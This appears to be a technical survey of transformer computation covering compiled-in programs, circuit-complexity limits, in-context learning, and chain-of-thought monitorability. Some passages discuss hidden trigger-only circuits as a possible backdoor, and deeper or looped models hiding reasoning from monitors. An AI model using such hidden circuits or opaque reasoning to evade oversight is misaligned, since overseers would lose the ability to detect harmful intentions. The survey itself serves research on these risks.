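The shortcut depends on each head selecting only the highest-scoring key. Softmax mixes in all the others, though Tzamos suggests approximating it by retrieving the best k keys from a series of nested hulls. The method extends to three dimensions but becomes less efficient in higher ones, and most language models have heads with many more than three dimensions. Percepta's network produced over 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. Running a compiled Sudoku solver, it took under three minutes to solve a famously difficult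 puzzle by Arto Inkala.

### A computer that overwrites its state

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) returned to the looped design and made it more practical. It has 22 instructions and needs only eight layers, compared with ten in the SUBLEQ construction by Turkcan's count (Giannou and colleagues count nine). All 22 instructions share a single subtraction layer, and the layers before it select operands whose difference is the right result. For example, Loom copies a value by subtracting zero from it.

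The subtraction takes one layer instead of three. For each digit of the result, the network computes the weighted difference D between the two numbers, using only that digit and the lower ones, and compares D with three thresholds. At the lowest digit, D can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the result is 1 unless D is 0. This is exclusive or, which no single ReLU unit can compute, so the network uses six. Turkcan checked the circuit on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

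A compiler translates a subset of C into Loom's instructions. The demonstrations include a playable game of Snake in 210 instructions and a Sudoku solver in 284. The solver originally took 1,085 because writing to a computed address required a separate branch for each array element. Adding an instruction that writes directly to a computed address removed those branches.

Loom stores the entire machine in a table of fixed size, by default 155 rows by 1,024 columns. The millionth instruction therefore takes the same amount of computation as the first, but the program and its data must fit in the table, and each instruction overwrites the previous state. Percepta's machine can keep adding to its trace and look up old values with little computation, but a million instructions may leave several million tokens to store. It also generates one token at a time with a causal mask, as language models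 do, while Loom's columns must be able to read from one another in both directions.

### Exact arithmetic inside a language model

These machines can run programs but cannot converse. Adding an exact program to an existing language model is harder, largely because of normalization, which Giannou and colleagues, Tzamos, and Turkcan all leave out of their networks. Many current language models use a variant called RMSNorm, which divides the whole residual stream at a position by its root mean square before a layer reads it. Much of the stream consists of features of the text, so the divisor varies across tokens and layers.

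A circuit might have to test whether a stored 7 exceeds 6.25. Normalization could turn the 7 into 0.7 or 70, so a fixed threshold of 6.25 doesn't work. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, reports that the scale varies by more than a factor of 250. The MLPs in the models Sah modified also have no biases, the constants that normally set a threshold. Their output shrinks toward zero as the input shrinks, and Sah proves that no single layer of this kind can act as a switch at every scale.

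Sah's solution stores a reference value of 1 next to each number. Normalization multiplies the reference r and the number v by the same unknown factor, so their ratio v/r still gives the right value. The MLP can compute this ratio with a row of gated units, each responding to inputs about 1.7 times smaller than the one before:

v/r ≈ (12Δ/π²) Σₖ SiLU(−e^(kΔ) r) · (−e^(kΔ) v)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The units are spaced logarithmically, with spacing Δ = 0.55. Multiplying both r and v by the same factor is equivalent to shifting along the row of units, so the sum barely changes if the row extends far enough in both directions. The spacing introduces a relative error of less than 0.00001.

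The circuit also needs space in the stream to store its numbers. The pretrained features of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B take up all 2,560 dimensions. When Sah cleared some of those dimensions for the circuit, arithmetic worked, but the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) rose from 14 to over 1,700. Sah therefore widened the stream by 1,140 dimensions and corrected the normalization for the extra width. Without that correction, the model's score on science questions dropped from 77.3% to 57.5%.

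The circuits add, subtract and multiply signed integers of up to six digits, with multiplication restricted to smaller pairs of numbers. Sah computed their weights directly, without training examples. For comparison, Sah also fine-tuned both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples with LoRA, a common method that freezes a model and trains a small addition to its weights. All versions took the same test:

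| Version | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| With the added circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

Fine-tuning made Alibaba's Qwen worse. The run lasted only 400 steps, however, so the comparison does not show how well fine-tuning could do with more data or a better setup. Fine-tuning also damaged the models' ability to continue a sentence after a calculation in the middle of it. The fine-tuned models never completed the sentence fluently, while the models with circuits did so in 98% to 100% of cases.

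A circuit's correct answer helps only if the rest of the model can use it. Granite normally reads numbers in chunks of up to three digits. With an early version of the circuit that wrote one digit at a time, Granite's score on 60 school math word problems fell from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems that went from right to wrong, the arithmetic was correct but Granite misread the digits. Writing the answers in Granite's usual chunks fixed this. Even then, the circuits raised scores on the full set of 1,319 problems by less than one percentage point in both models. They stay inactive for decimals, chains of operations and dollar amounts, which are common in such problems.

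Number formats cause further trouble. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent every integer above 256. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story-writing model into Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained the small model to use only yes-or-no units whose sums stay in a narrow range, so that bfloat16 could reproduce every calculation exactly.

Their work also shows how much computation a general-purpose processor can require inside a language model. An earlier project, QwenPU, built a processor into Qwen3.5-4B and used it to run another small story model, written as a C program. Chawla and Dhiman report that each token of the inner model required about 53,000 tokens from the outer one, or about 25,000 per character. LM² needs one token per character because its added layers compute the story model directly. It can run only that model, though, and its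 restricted arithmetic makes it worse at predicting stories, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 for the model on QwenPU.

### Weights written by AI agents

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the inventors of the SUBLEQ transformer, had wanted to attach such circuits to language models since 2023 but found writing them by hand too painful. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes how he gave the job to Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The agent ran a small model, looked for patterned errors that a simple program could fix, wrote the program as weights, and kept it if the scores went up. He calls the results implants, which are separate modules that leave the model's own weights unchanged and stay off until triggered.

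One implant, a calculator, raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. Nine implants together raised the base version of Qwen3-0.6B from 41% to 55% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The benchmark gain is less informative than the calculator result, which researchers can check by inspecting the calculator and testing it on any numbers within its range. An agent that keeps whatever improves its benchmark score may be fitting its programs to that benchmark, unless the final test uses questions the agent has never used.

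The idea of letting language models write weights comes from Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab, who named it weight-space programming in a November 2026 blog post from MIT. According to *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), they gave a language model another network's weights in a Python session and found that the model could work out what the network computed and edit the network without gradient descent.

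Follow-up studies suggest that the models first devise an ordinary program and then translate it into weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) proposes this explanation. It rebuilt and examined 21 of the 24 written transformers that earlier work had released for language tasks. In these, 99% of the weights were exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two, which is what compiled networks look like, unlike trained ones. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found a matching pattern in miniature Atari games, where models could write a playing strategy as Python code before they could write one as network weights.

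It is less clear whether agents can reliably edit a language model's weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, an agent received 16 examples of a task and edited the model to perform it without examples. The edits were memory units that return a stored value in a particular context, which makes them more like a lookup table than a general procedure. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several agents on 42 tasks and concluded that the best could write small control programs, but that even these could not yet patch language models.

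### Why not call a calculator?

A language model can already write a short program, have an outside interpreter run it and read the result. When Sah passed Granite's arithmetic to Python, all the answers in a test of 1,200 problems were correct, compared with 97.1% for the built-in circuit, and the model needed no new weights. For longer computations, an ordinary processor is also much faster, because it does not need thousands of forward passes to run a small C program.

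Tzamos replies that a tool returns only an answer, whereas a built-in computer leaves every step in the trace. But an outside interpreter can log its steps too, and the model could read the log. Percepta also hasn't shown a language model using such a trace. As Sah points out, Percepta's network is a dedicated virtual machine, not a general language model.

There are better reasons to build a program into a model. Some organizations do not let models run code, and Sah notes that an interpreter gives attackers another way into a system. A built-in circuit can also pass its result to later layers during the same forward pass, which an outside tool cannot do without special access to the model's internals. One of Papailiopoulos's implants detects likely mistakes from inside the model and makes it reconsider, which raised accuracy on school math problems from 52% to 56%.

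Training can then teach the model when to rely on an implant. After reinforcement learning on these math problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 80% with implants and 68% without them. However, the main comparison does not include a model trained with an external calculator, so it does not show that implants are better than calculators.

Sah's circuits contribute exactly nothing unless a calculation triggers them. The same technique could hide a harmful behavior that responds only to a secret input, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to find it. Sah recommends inspecting the weights of downloaded models for signs of added circuits, such as extra dimensions and unusually sparse blocks.

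### Built machines and trained models

In all these cases, a person or a program set the weights deliberately. Giannou and colleagues thought models such as GPT-3 could conceivably contain similar subroutines, but urged caution because their method of designing weights has nothing in common with how language models learn.

The arithmetic results support that caution. Sah's first attempt, which cleared space in the existing stream, shows that weights for near-perfect six-digit arithmetic exist even at Granite's original width. Ordinary training hadn't produced them, and in Sah's version they ruined the model's language. We can't tell from this experiment whether any weights at that width could handle both arithmetic and language.

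The circuits also don't explain what the original models were doing. Qwen got 73.7% of the answers right without any circuit, so it had some method of calculating, and there is no reason to expect that this method resembled the one in Sah's circuits. Training can sometimes produce a general-purpose computer too, as in recent work on transformers that Tzamos cites.

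## What can a single forward pass not compute?

The machines in the previous section run long programs by adding loops or tokens. A single pass through an ordinary transformer can do neither, so a 40-layer network performs only about 40 rounds of sequential work, whether the input has ten tokens or a million.

Many problems don't need more rounds as the input gets longer. For example, counting how often a letter occurs takes one head and one MLP, however long the text is. Other problems do seem to need more rounds for longer inputs, and the standard example is composing a list of permutations.

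### Eight permutations

Imagine five objects in a row and a list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction has five digits, which give the new places of the objects now in places 1 to 5. For example, 23145 moves the first object to place 2, the second to place 3 and the third to place 1, and leaves the other two where they are. The task is to find the single instruction that has the same effect as the whole list:

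23145, 12453, 21435, 23451, 13254, 31245, 12534, 54321

The obvious method is to keep a running result. Under the first two instructions, the object in place 2 moves to place 3 and then to place 4. Following all five objects gives 24153. Adding the remaining instructions one at a time gives 13254, 24315, 35214, 25134, 24153 and finally 42513. This takes seven steps, and each step after the first needs the result of the one before.

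A tree gets the same answer faster by combining neighbors in pairs:

| Round | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24153, 32541, 32154, 54132 |
| 2 | 24315, 14523 |
| 3 | 42513 |

The tree also makes seven combinations, but it needs only three rounds because several combinations happen at once. For 1,024 instructions, it would need 10 rounds instead of 1,023 steps. The tree works because grouping the instructions differently doesn't change the result, as long as they stay in the same order. Swapping the first two instructions, for example, would change the result from 24153 to 23451.

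A transformer can run a version of the tree called a parallel scan. In the first round, an attention head at each position fetches the instruction one place back, and the MLP looks up the combination of the two instructions in a table. The second round does the same with the result from two places back, and the third with the result from four places back. Each position then holds the answer for the list up to that point, so position 8 holds the answer for the whole list. All eight instructions here are even permutations, meaning each can be made with an even number of swaps. There are 60 even permutations of five items, so the table has 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries.

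The number of rounds still grows slowly with the length of the list. Looking up all eight instructions at once would avoid this, but the table would need 60⁸ entries, or about 170 trillion. An attention head can average over the whole input, which allows a different kind of shortcut. If every instruction rotated the row by some number of places, the network could add up the rotations and ignore their order. Complexity theory gives strong reason to think no such shortcut exists for permutations of five objects.

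### TC⁰ and NC¹

Theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length n.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that such a family can solve using threshold gates, with the same depth at every input length and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially in n. A threshold gate can read any number of bits and checks whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1.

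NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, each with at most two inputs, whose depth grows at most in proportion to log n. A circuit of these gates with depth about log n can replace a threshold gate on n bits, so NC¹ contains TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. They assume that, for an input of n tokens, every number in the network has at most a constant times log n bits, which is enough to store a position or a count but not to pack a long input into a single vector. They also assume that computing the MLPs takes little memory. Under these assumptions, a threshold circuit of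 constant depth can do everything a layer does, including sums over all n positions, so the circuit for a fixed number of layers also has constant depth.

The assumption about precision is generous, since real models use 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of input length. Older proofs that transformers are Turing-complete relied on infinite precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) showed that the limit still holds at precision far beyond anything practical. As a lower bound on what transformers can compute, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed one that can evaluate a TC⁰ circuit written into its input.

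### Why five objects?

In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. The proof turns logic gates into lists of permutations. Each input contributes a particular permutation if it is true, or the identity permutation, which moves nothing, if it is false.

For "x and y", the list has four entries. The first is a = 23451 if x is true, the second is b = 31524 if y is true, and the last two are the inverses of a and b under the same conditions. If x is false, only b and its inverse remain, and they cancel. If y is false, a and its inverse cancel. If both are true, the entries don't cancel in this order, and the result is 35214.

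Like a and b, 35214 moves all five objects around in one cycle, so after relabeling the objects, it can serve as the signal for "true" in a larger expression. A NOT gate needs only one more permutation. Each level of AND gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit with depth proportional to log n becomes a list of polynomial length. The method fails with four or fewer objects because after a few levels every list composes to 12345.

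So if a single fixed-depth transformer could compose lists of every length, it could solve every problem in NC¹. Since such a transformer can't solve anything outside TC⁰, the two classes would be equal. By similar reasoning, Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that these transformers can't solve every system of linear equations exactly, unless TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

### What more depth, width or text can do

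There are several ways to give a transformer more computation, and they differ greatly in how much they help with a list of n permutations:

| Extension | Enough for every n? |
|---|---|
| width or padding tokens that grow as a polynomial in n | no, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| a block looped a fixed number of times | no, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| a block looped about log n times | yes |
| about log n tokens of chain of thought | no, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |
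| about n tokens of chain of thought | yes |

Logarithmic looping works because each loop performs one round of the tree. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a transformer that repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times (rounded up), then applies nine final layers. This design can recognize any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading from left to right. Composing even permutations qualifies because the running result has only 60 possible values. Most of the block computes which positions take part in the current round, which requires division with remainder. Without weight sharing, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, which is 17 for eight permutations.

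The same idea can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. A path of at most eight steps from i to j exists if some midpoint k lies within four steps of both, so each round doubles the path length the transformer can detect. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers and n³ padding tokens, which are blank tokens that give the transformer an extra position to work in for each combination of i, k and j. A 32-layer transformer could handle 128 points, but would need about two million padding tokens.

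Padding does not add rounds. With a fixed number of layers, a transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its padding or width grows polynomially in n. The same is true of a looped transformer that always runs two or four loops, since its total depth is still fixed.

With chain of thought, the model can write down the running result after each instruction, so each pass needs to combine only two permutations. The eight instructions above take seven written results. A list of 1,024 takes 1,023, compared with 10 loops of the block. Looping loses this advantage on problems that do not break up into a tree. Merrill and Sabharwal note that logarithmic depth is probably not enough for linear equations. Long serial computations need many more loops, as in the SUBLEQ machine, or many more tokens.

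Recurrent layers add sequential steps in another way, by passing a state from each token to the next. A single layer of a classical recurrent network can keep the running result and update it with every instruction, but the tokens then have to wait for one another, which slows down training. State-space layers avoid the wait by making the update linear:

new state = A · (old state) + b

Two linear updates compose into a single linear update, just as two permutations compose into a single permutation, so a parallel scan can compute them. In many of these layers, the matrix A only rescales each entry of the state. The order of the rescalings then doesn't matter, and a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute the result, so a fixed stack of such layers stays within TC⁰. A layer in which the input selects a full matrix A can do more, because a five-by-five matrix can permute five objects.

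### Limits on real inputs

These theorems concern inputs of every length, but real inputs are bounded, so the impossibility result does not rule out a deep model that solves every case it will meet. By the formula 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5, a 32-layer transformer can compose up to 64 permutations in one pass, and an 80-layer one up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.

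To see how much depth is needed in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million lists of even permutations, with up to 1,024 in a list. For each network, they measured the longest list prefix that it could compose with at least 95% accuracy, and kept the best run for each size. For a width of 512, the number of layers d and the length n roughly followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

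According to this fit, doubling the number of permutations took about five more layers. Six layers were enough for about 23 permutations, and 24 layers for about 310. Extra width helped much less: doubling the width of a six-layer network added about seven permutations.

The slope of 4.8 is close to the construction's 4, which supports the prediction that depth has to grow with the logarithm of the length. But the trained networks needed fewer layers overall than the construction, which would take 41 for 310 permutations. The construction is exact, while the test allowed some errors, and a proof doesn't need to use as few layers as possible. The similar slopes also don't show that the trained networks used the same tree as the construction. Training gave the networks the correct running result at every position, which helps more than the final answer alone.

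Language models can do a lot without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures tasks by how long they take people and estimates the length at which a model answering without a chain of thought succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that length is probably around 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the existing tasks were too short to measure Astra well. It is compatible with a forward pass being limited to TC⁰, since many tasks that take a person half an hour may require knowledge or parallel search more than a long series of dependent steps.

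### Reading a model's reasoning

Because depth is limited, an ordinary language model has to write down some intermediate results when a computation needs more sequential steps than one pass provides, and people or automated monitors can read them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for monitoring this text to catch misbehavior. It points out that reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer without directly grading the chain of thought, so the text may contain intentions that the model has learned not to show in its answers.

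*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between two points that people can read, such as tokens. Each operation counted has at most two inputs, so a sum of eight numbers has depth 3, by the same pairing as the permutations. The paper calculates an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for Google's Gemma 3 27B with a context of T tokens, which is only 11,662 at the maximum context. A longer chain of thought doesn't increase the depth any further, because every token is a new readable point.

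Looping does increase it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives an approximate formula for standard transformers:

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 4,920. Running all its layers four times would raise this to 19,680. None of the open chain-of-thought models that Redwood Research examined exceeded 17,000. If the model passed its internal state back to its first layer a thousand times instead of writing tokens, its depth would reach 4.9 million. Recurrent layers can also add depth. Redwood Research finds it somewhat concerning that the Chinese model Kimi-K3 has unusually high depth per layer because of a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet.

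The measured depth depends on which intermediate steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole block of text in up to 48 steps instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't understand the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can. Low depth doesn't guarantee that a chain of thought is a complete or accurate account of the model's reasoning. A model with low depth has to write out long serial computations, but a harmful decision that takes only a few steps may never appear in the text. Training can also change what the words mean to the model.

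Looping does not have to make a model much deeper. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a looped language model with 27 layers that each run twice in a row, giving 54 layers of computation, compared with 48 in their ordinary reference model. Other looped models use more loops, with four in Ouro and 32 in Huginn. Training a model with 32 loops takes about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 times as many weights, which has been a practical reason to use few loops.

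### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that an anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping.

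OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and says that it is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The overview doesn't mention looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" but, as Hashim points out, did not deny that it used recurrence. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats a small amount of looping as established, while *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still called Astra "reportedly" looped on December 5.

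If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from being able to reason indefinitely without writing anything down. Doubling the depth can still matter, though. On a strictly serial task, it allows at most about twice as many steps before the model has to write something down. On a task that breaks up into a tree, like the permutations, it roughly squares the length that a pass can handle. Redwood Research estimates that a doubling through looping would equal years of ordinary growth in depth.

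It is also unclear whether looping caused the drop in monitorability. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that greater capability fully explains it, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

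Research from OpenAI gives some support to both explanations. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and after some architectural changes. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. This would happen even without looping, but adding loops also partly removes the limit that leads models to reason in text.

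Outsiders could estimate how much looping contributes much better if they knew how many layers Astra has and how many times it repeats them. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence of how their architectures affect monitoring. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail about Astra, the company referred him to Pachocki's post.

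## Can a forward pass learn from the examples in its prompt?

If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, a language model will usually translate that word into French. Its weights don't change, so any learning from the examples has to happen in the forward pass. Researchers call this in-context learning. A fixed number of layers can be enough, because a learning algorithm can process many examples in parallel and may need only a few rounds.

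Much of the research tests networks on linear regression instead of language. Each prompt contains pairs (x, y) that follow y = w·x, where the weights w are unknown and differ from prompt to prompt. The prompt ends with a new x, and the network has to predict its y. Statisticians have many algorithms for this problem, so researchers can compare a network's predictions with those of each algorithm.

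### A gradient step as an attention head

Gradient descent improves a guess for the weights by repeatedly moving it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For N examples, the squared error of a guess W is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If W starts at zero, the terms W·xᵢ vanish and the new weights are (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

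ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a head that uses linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, computes exactly this sum. The new input x is the query, the example inputs xᵢ are the keys, and the targets yᵢ are the values.

For example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) both lie on the line y = 2x. With a new input of 3, the dot products are 3 and 6. A learning rate of 0.4 gives

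ŷ = (0.4/2) × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

This is the right answer, although the slope 2 never appears as a separate number. One step is enough because 0.4 happens to be the ideal learning rate for these two inputs. With a rate of 0.1, the prediction would be only 1.5.

Each additional step of gradient descent takes another layer. Each token in the construction holds an input and its target, and each layer subtracts the latest step's change in prediction from the targets. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives a slope of 0.5, which reduces the targets from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. The second layer repeats the step on these remainders and adds 0.375 to the slope, for a total of 0.875. Each layer removes a quarter of the remaining error in this example. The token with the new input starts with a target of 0, so the subtractions leave it holding the negative of the prediction, and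 the final readout reverses the sign.

### Ridge regression, one example at a time

Regression also has an exact solution. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖², which keeps the weights small when the data are scarce or noisy:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs. With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares. The hard part for a transformer is inverting the matrix.

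Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, avoid a full inversion by adding the examples one at a time. If A⁻¹ is already known, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse after adding an example x:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(xᵀA⁻¹) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

The right-hand side requires only multiplication, subtraction and division by a single number. Akyürek and colleagues build the update from four operations that each fit in one transformer layer: copying entries between positions, multiplying matrices, dividing by a number, and applying a fixed linear map.

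For the same two points and λ = 1, the inverse starts at 1. Adding the input 1 gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and adding the input 2 gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The sum of the products xy is 10, so the slope is 10/6 and the prediction for 3 is 5, compared with 6 without the penalty.

An update takes a constant number of layers, but the residual stream has to store a d-by-d matrix for d-dimensional inputs. Akyürek and colleagues also construct a gradient step on a single example, for which a width proportional to d is enough.

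### What training finds

To see whether training finds the gradient step, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples, using a new regression problem every time. They compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate they could find. The two had the same loss and almost identical predictions. When the test inputs were larger than in training, both got worse in the same way, because a learning rate suits only a certain range of inputs. (With the points (2, 4) and (4, 8), a rate of 0.4 would turn the prediction of 6 into 24.)

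After von Oswald and colleagues corrected for one arbitrary scale factor, the trained weight matrices also looked like the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. So this small network can implement gradient descent, and training it produces weights that do.

There is also a mathematical reason for this outcome. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear attention can do no better than a single gradient step. When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, one learning rate for all directions is a poor compromise. According to the summary by Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, the paper *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) showed that the best weights then perform a preconditioned step:

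ŷ = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ A x)

The matrix A sets a suitable step size for each direction. The model learns A during training from the typical spread of the inputs, then uses the same A for every prompt.

Ott analyzed a network that applies the same linear attention layer twice to two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 examples in the prompt, the best matrix is diagonal and only rescales the gradient. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient, which no standard version of gradient descent does.

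Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce their behavior by letting each layer also transform the inputs:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

The columns of X are the example inputs. The transformation shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. If XXᵀ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, γ = 0.5 changes them to 0.25 and about 0.09. Their ratio falls from 10 to less than 3, so a single learning rate works much better for both directions.

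This is an argument that trained transformers use something closer to a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Newton's method, the standard example, squared the relative error at each step in the earlier calculation of 1/4, taking it from 60% to 36%, 13% and 1.7%. Plain gradient descent can only multiply the error by a constant factor at each step. The corrections in the trained networks also compound, because every layer works on inputs that earlier layers have already corrected. Von Oswald and colleagues still classify the method as a variant of gradient descent, and the distinction between the two is partly a matter of naming.

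The evidence is also weaker for deep networks. In a two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers, averaging the trained and constructed weights again did not raise the loss. In a five-layer network with separate weights for each layer, averaging did raise the loss, even though the trained and constructed networks made almost identical predictions.

Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with softmax and MLPs on prompts of 40 examples. The algorithm that best matched the networks' predictions changed with depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares. They did so with a narrower residual stream than the ridge construction needs, so they probably didn't learn that construction.

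### Softmax attention and classification

Softmax makes a single gradient step on regression harder to implement. Von Oswald and colleagues could not get one softmax head to match the step. Two heads can come close because softmax is almost linear for small scores, as in the FLEQ matrix multiplication, and subtracting one head's output from the other's cancels the constant part.

Softmax is useful for classification. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained one-layer transformers on prompts with 100 labeled points from five classes. All points had length 1, so the squared distance between an example and the new point is 2 − 2xᵢ·x. The exponential of their dot product therefore falls off with distance like a bell curve, so the nearest examples have the most influence on the predicted label.

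Dragutinović and colleagues proved that this amounts to one gradient step for a classifier with bell-shaped features. The softmax denominator acts as a learning rate that shrinks when many examples lie close to the new point. Most trained networks behaved this way. Some instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels, which also works.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found a case in which softmax attention is exact. The labels are +1 or −1, and zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. A weight vector θ classifies an example correctly if θ·zᵢ is positive. The loss is the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ), and dividing its gradient by the loss gives the update

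θ ← θ + η Σᵢ softmaxᵢ(−θ·zᵢ) zᵢ

The sum is an ordinary attention head with −θ as the query and the zᵢ as both keys and values. The head gives the most weight to the examples that θ classifies worst. If two examples have θ·z equal to 0 and 2, the first gets 88% of the weight. Stacking such layers moves θ toward the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

Zhang and Cao also proved that training can produce this layer, but with more direct supervision than usual. They trained one layer on targets from a single step of ordinary gradient descent, then looped the trained layer. The layer nevertheless learned the normalized step.

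### Several algorithms, one answer

The rival explanation is that in-context learning is Bayesian inference. In this account, training gives the model a prior, which is a set of possible tasks with a probability for each. The examples in the prompt make some tasks more plausible than others, and the model averages the predictions for each task, weighted by how plausible the task is.

This can be hard to tell apart from gradient descent. Suppose a model has learned that the slope is always 1 or 3, equally often, and that the targets contain noise with a variance of 0.25. The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit both slopes equally badly, so the Bayesian average is a slope of 2, and the prediction for 3 is again 6. Other prompts separate the methods:

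| Method | (1, 2), (2, 4) | (1, 2.5), (2, 5) | (2, 4), (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, η = 0.4 | 6 | 7.5 | 24 |
| Least squares | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.25 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Bayesian average over slopes 1 and 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

A match on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence, and researchers have to look for prompts on which the candidates give different predictions. Akyürek and colleagues used prompts with fewer examples than input dimensions, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly. The predictions of their largest networks matched those of the shortest such vector, which is the one least squares uses. When the researchers added noise, the best match was ridge regression with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. Ridge regression with this λ gives exactly the Bayesian prediction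 when the weights come from a normal distribution, so the result supports both accounts. The Bayesian account describes which answer is best given a prior, and gradient descent is one way to compute an answer.

Some methods always give the same result, so only a network's intermediate values can show which one it computes. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that one gradient step from zero always gives the same result as kernel smoothing, which averages the targets of similar examples. Ridge regression also gives the same weights whether a program updates the inverse one example at a time or solves the whole system at once.

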